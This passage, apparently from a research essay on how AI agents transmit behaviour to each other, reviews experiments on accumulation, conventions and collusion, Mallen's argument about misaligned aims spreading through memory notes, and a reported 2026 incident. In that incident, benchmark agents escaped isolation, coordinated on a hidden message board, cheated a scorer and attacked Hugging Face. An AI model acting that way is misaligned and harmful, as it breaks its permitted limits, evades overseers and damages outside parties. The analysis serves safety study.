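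The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 157 hard problems. With so few problems, the base model's 4.5-point drop in accuracy could easily be chance, though the drops of 13 and 14 points in the other Qwen models probably aren't. It is less clear that losing the tool caused these larger drops. Between rounds 2 and 3, the DPO model used the tool less often, yet its accuracy rose from 43.3 to 52.2 percent. Some of the lost accuracy may come from a history full of easy problems, which could encourage shallow reasoning whether or not the model uses a tool.

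Han and colleagues didn't run an outer loop, and whether one would penalise these agents depends on the tasks used for scoring. The GRPO model lost about 0.5 units per hard problem. If its tool use on simple problems also fell by 40 percentage points with no loss of accuracy, it would save 0.2 units on each simple problem, and a test with more than 2.5 simple problems for every hard one would favour the agent that had drifted. A test with a larger share of hard problems would select against it, but only after the agent had finished its working period and made its mistakes.

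## What happens when agents learn from one another within a generation

An agent that learns alone has to discover each bad habit by itself, as the simulated service agent did with refunds. When agents can read each other's messages, one agent's discovery can reach all the others before the next selection step. Human culture became powerful because people improved on what they copied, so it matters whether artificial agents can also improve on what they copy.

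### Building on what others learned

In *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert within a single episode. Each agent had to work out the order in which to visit several identical goals in a simulated three-dimensional world. The expert was sometimes absent, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. Cook and colleagues point out that knowledge in such experiments passed only once, from an expert to a student.

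Cook and colleagues extended this to a chain of groups, in which each group watches the best performer from the previous group. They set a demanding test for accumulation: if each of *G* groups learns for a time *T*, the last group must earn more reward than a single agent that learns for *G* × *T*.

They used three tasks. The first was the hidden digit sequence, in which an agent gained a point for each correct guess and lost one for each error. In the second, an agent had to reach goals in an unknown order on a 7 × 7 grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of it. In the third, it had to find a short route through a set of cities without seeing where all of them were.

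When agents learned in context, chains beat single learners on all three tasks. The evidence from the route task is weaker because single agents trained for long lives made no real progress, so the chains could only be usefully compared with agents trained for short ones. When agents learned by changing their weights, a chain needed only one handover on the digit task, and two on the route task, to beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five groups. Single learners had settled on early habits and stopped improving, so some of the gain came from starting afresh, but combining a chain with partial network resets worked better than using either alone.

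For the in-context version, Cook and colleagues first trained the agents alongside an artificial teacher that made mistakes. Agents whose teacher was too accurate relied on copying and later accumulated less, while those whose teacher was too erratic never learned to use others' behaviour. On the digit task, chains of well-trained agents eventually outperformed the imperfect teachers.

All this can happen within one generation, as defined here. The algorithm chose which elder the newcomers watched but didn't change the trained weights, so knowledge could build up over many lives before the outer loop acted on the model. The accumulation also raised the score, as we would expect, because each agent pursued the same reward that the algorithm used to choose the elder.

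Later experiments with language models also found accumulation, under certain conditions. Agents in Zhuang's *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) solve mathematics problems, check each other's solutions, store those that pass in a shared memory and then train on them. Small models gained 8.8 to 18.9 points on average, and peer checking contributed most. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that agents built on each other's creations only when environmental pressure, limits on their abilities and lasting shared objects reinforced one another. Greater intelligence alone was not enough, and some of the simulated societies collapsed.

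Agents can also pass on things the recipients could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), only sufficiently strong models developed a new language, but weaker models could learn it from them. Testing the weaker models alone would therefore underestimate what they might do alongside stronger ones.

When agents learn from one another, the behavior that spreads may not be the one that scores best. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of neural networks to communicate about images and found that more conventional languages were easier to learn. A language that is easier to learn is more likely to be passed on. In this case, being conventional also helps with the task, since agents communicate better when they share conventions, but a bad habit that was easy to learn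 would have the same advantage in spreading.

### Conventions that no agent chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of language-model agents come to agree. In each interaction, two of 24 agents picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The whole population was using one letter by round 15 with every model except the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

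Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when they had no memories. The bias came from how agents responded to their histories. In a version with only two letters, M and Q, agents with one mixed history chose M 85 percent of the time, while agents with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this added up over repeated interactions, and testing each agent with an empty memory would have missed them.

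The letters were arbitrary, so it made no difference to the score which one won. A simple extension, which is an illustration and not part of the experiment, shows how a convention could lower it. Suppose a match earns 1 point, a mismatch costs 1, and the selection criterion adds 0.4 whenever an agent uses convention A instead of B. If a share *p* of the population uses A, the expected scores are

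A: 2*p* − 0.6, B: 1 − 2*p*.

A does better only if *p* is above 0.4. A population that has settled on B earns 1 point per interaction when it could earn 1.4 with A, but any agent that switches alone does worse. Selection among these agents can't correct this, because they all have the same score. Only a comparison with a separate population that uses A would reveal the loss.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched to that letter. The number needed depended on the model and on the letter, since a favoured letter was harder to displace. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. A committed minority could therefore make a population drop a bad convention or adopt one.

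### Strategies that spread through a group

Han and colleagues tested whether agents would abandon a trained preference after seeing others do so. Eight agents based on Qwen3-8B played a game for three rounds. In each round, an agent could collude or hold back, and collusion succeeded if the number of colluders reached a threshold. Success increased an agent's capital by 20%. If collusion failed, colluders lost 20% of their capital, while the others kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done.

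Some agents had extra training, with DPO or GRPO, to make them hold back. With a threshold of four, 76.8 percent of agents without this training colluded at first, compared with 57.1 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after GRPO. The sample is small, as these percentages correspond to 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, the number eight agents would make across the seven versions of the game.

Collusion increased over the rounds when the threshold was two or four. In one group trained with GRPO, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts usually failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. The threshold mattered more than the size of the reward. With a threshold of six, collusion among untrained agents rose only when the gain from success was four times the loss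 from failure.

A group that succeeds in the first round has little reason to return to its trained preference, so training may work mainly by making an early success less likely. If the agents had decided independently at the rates above, at least four of eight would have colluded 98 percent of the time without extra training, 78 percent after DPO and 31 percent after GRPO.

The word "collusion" makes the behaviour sound worse than it was. In one version, the agents chose whether to invest in a shared pool or keep their money, with instructions to maximise their capital. Three successful rounds would turn 1 unit into 1.73, while an agent in a group where nobody invested would still have 1. The agents departed from what their extra training had taught them, but they did better at maximising capital. When collusion lost money, learning from each other's results also led most of them to give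 it up within three rounds.

It is harder to tell how much of the spread was imitation. In the investment version, a success multiplied every agent's capital by 1.2, even if the agent had held back. If the same rule applied in the group that went from five colluders to eight, the last three gained nothing extra by joining, except some protection if others dropped out. Two of them reasoned from the number of peers who had already joined, which suggests that their peers' example had some influence. But every agent also saw its own reward. An experimenter could separate the two influences by hiding the other agents' choices and leaving the rewards visible.

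Han and colleagues' second game has the same ambiguity. Eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number, such as a city's limit on noise at night. Some were assigned to raise it and the others to lower it. An agent violated its role if it proposed a move in the wrong direction or no change. Violations were more common when seven agents faced one than when the sides were nearly equal. They became more frequent over the rounds with the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed rare in agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles.

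The scoring rule explains why a lone agent might change sides. An agent's reward was the actual change in the number divided by the change it had proposed, capped at −1 and 1. Suppose the noise limit starts at 60 decibels and a bar owner, who is supposed to raise it, proposes 70. If the residents bring it down to 56, the owner's reward is −4/10, or −0.4. With the same result, a proposal of 55 would have earned −4/−5, or 0.8. The owner was supposed to push the limit up but could earn more by proposing to lower it, so an agent that learned from experience had good reason to follow the reward.

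### Aims that encourage their own copying

A strategy that spreads because it benefits its users should stop spreading when the benefit ends, but an aim that gives its holders a reason to spread it might not. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen considers many instances of one model that share a long-term memory. Most instances care only about their current task. Occasionally, one forms an aim that extends beyond its task, which gives it a reason to write notes that will lead later instances to share the aim. An instance with a short-term aim has no such reason, so long-term aims should be copied more often.

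In Mallen's example, an AI instance dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it leaves a note urging later instances to care more. After many rounds of notes, the concern could become strong enough to motivate an attempt to take control of the developer. Tests before release might miss this aim because it was rare or didn't exist then.

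Whether such an aim spreads depends on how many others each carrier converts, as with a human practice that lowers fitness. Suppose one instance in 10,000 has the aim, and each carrier's notes convert two others in one round of reading and writing, then lose their effect. The number of carriers would double each round and reach about 40 percent of instances after 12 rounds, if we ignore instances that receive the notes twice. If each carrier converted only 0.9 others on average, the aim would die out. Wanting to spread the aim should raise this average, but not necessarily above 1.

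Critics reply that selection among written memories is probably weaker and more benign than the reinforcement learning that shaped the model. If a model finished that training without long-term aims of this kind, a few paragraphs of text are unlikely to give it any. Memories that bring quick success should also outcompete slower ones, because a memory that helps only after six months goes through very few rounds of selection. These critics therefore expect agents in the near future to pick up habits of careless work and cheating, which already appear in training, rather than a desire for power.

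Mallen answers that an instance has more reason to think about the long term in deployment than in training, because its work remains and later instances may continue the same project. In training, almost nothing it does outlasts the episode except through the change in its weights. The critics accept this point but still doubt that text alone could turn a well-behaved model into a schemer. Their case seems stronger for memories in plain text than for future systems that might store memories in other forms or keep updating their weights. It is also weaker if developers worked hard to remove long-term aims in training but ignored them afterwards.

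When Mallen made the argument, he called the risk speculative and said that no clear concrete example existed. In 2026 he offered a partial example in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and Mallen thinks the trait spread partly through what Grok read online. This suggests that a model's public output can carry a trait from one instance to others. But a nickname isn't a long-term aim, so the case doesn't test whether long-term aims are copied more than others. Mallen considered spread during use the most plausible way for current models to become consistently hostile. He still thought it quite unlikely, because the models were too unreliable and too poor at secrecy and long-term planning.

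### The July 2026 incident

A much larger case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how some of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

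About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack spread quickly among them by horizontal transmission, without a new round of training or selection. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined the board. Three days later, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds of agents soon turned to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 percent took part. A single post could reach every reader of the board, so one agent could recruit hundreds of others.

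Useful conventions took longer to spread. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, and told its peers how to use it. A third mailbox appeared after another eight hours, and within minutes an agent that had looked at it made its own, noting that it was following a new convention. The agents also developed rules for claiming tasks and vetoing each other's plans, though the rules sometimes failed.

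The agents' goals matter more here than how fast they learned. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved through the specified flaw, so an agent given one of these could pass only by cheating. METR found that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly because they wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining, while others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or gain access to shared resources. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They departed drastically from what OpenAI wanted, but the incident doesn't clearly show that they stopped pursuing what they were scored on.

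Some agents risked their own scores to help the group. They ran experiments that could make them fail their tasks, and a few crashed or ended their runs while sending useful information to the board. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. This is more like helping relatives than being indifferent to fitness. Suppose an agent with a 5 percent chance of passing gives up that chance, and 100 other agents each become one percentage point more likely to pass. The agent loses 0.05 expected passes, and the others together gain 1. This counts as a loss if each run is judged separately, but as a gain if the model is judged by all its runs.

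A shared mistake may have done the agents more harm. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, they had a general method of producing the right answers without solving the tasks. They hesitated to use it because they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. They warned newcomers not to look at answers obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the method would have worked. If this belief led agents to fail when they could have passed, bad information rather than a different aim would have caused the fitness divergence. But METR didn't closely examine their final submissions, so nobody has measured the loss.

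How much the agents learned that week is also uncertain. One researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Training may therefore have taught them to look for peers and help them, and they may have learned only the plans from the board. Some agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions, which would make joining the attack closer to obedience than imitation. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that those agents made mistakes.

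The content of the messages bears on the dispute over Mallen's argument. The agents mostly spread ways to cheat, as his critics would predict, and METR's account of their motives centres on the benchmark, not on a lasting ambition. But some of what the agents developed outlasted them. On July 13, after a case of mistaken identity, an agent introduced a method of signing messages to prove who had written them, and at least 19 agents had adopted it by the end of the day. Another group of agents later rediscovered the board and took up the practice from what the first group had left there.
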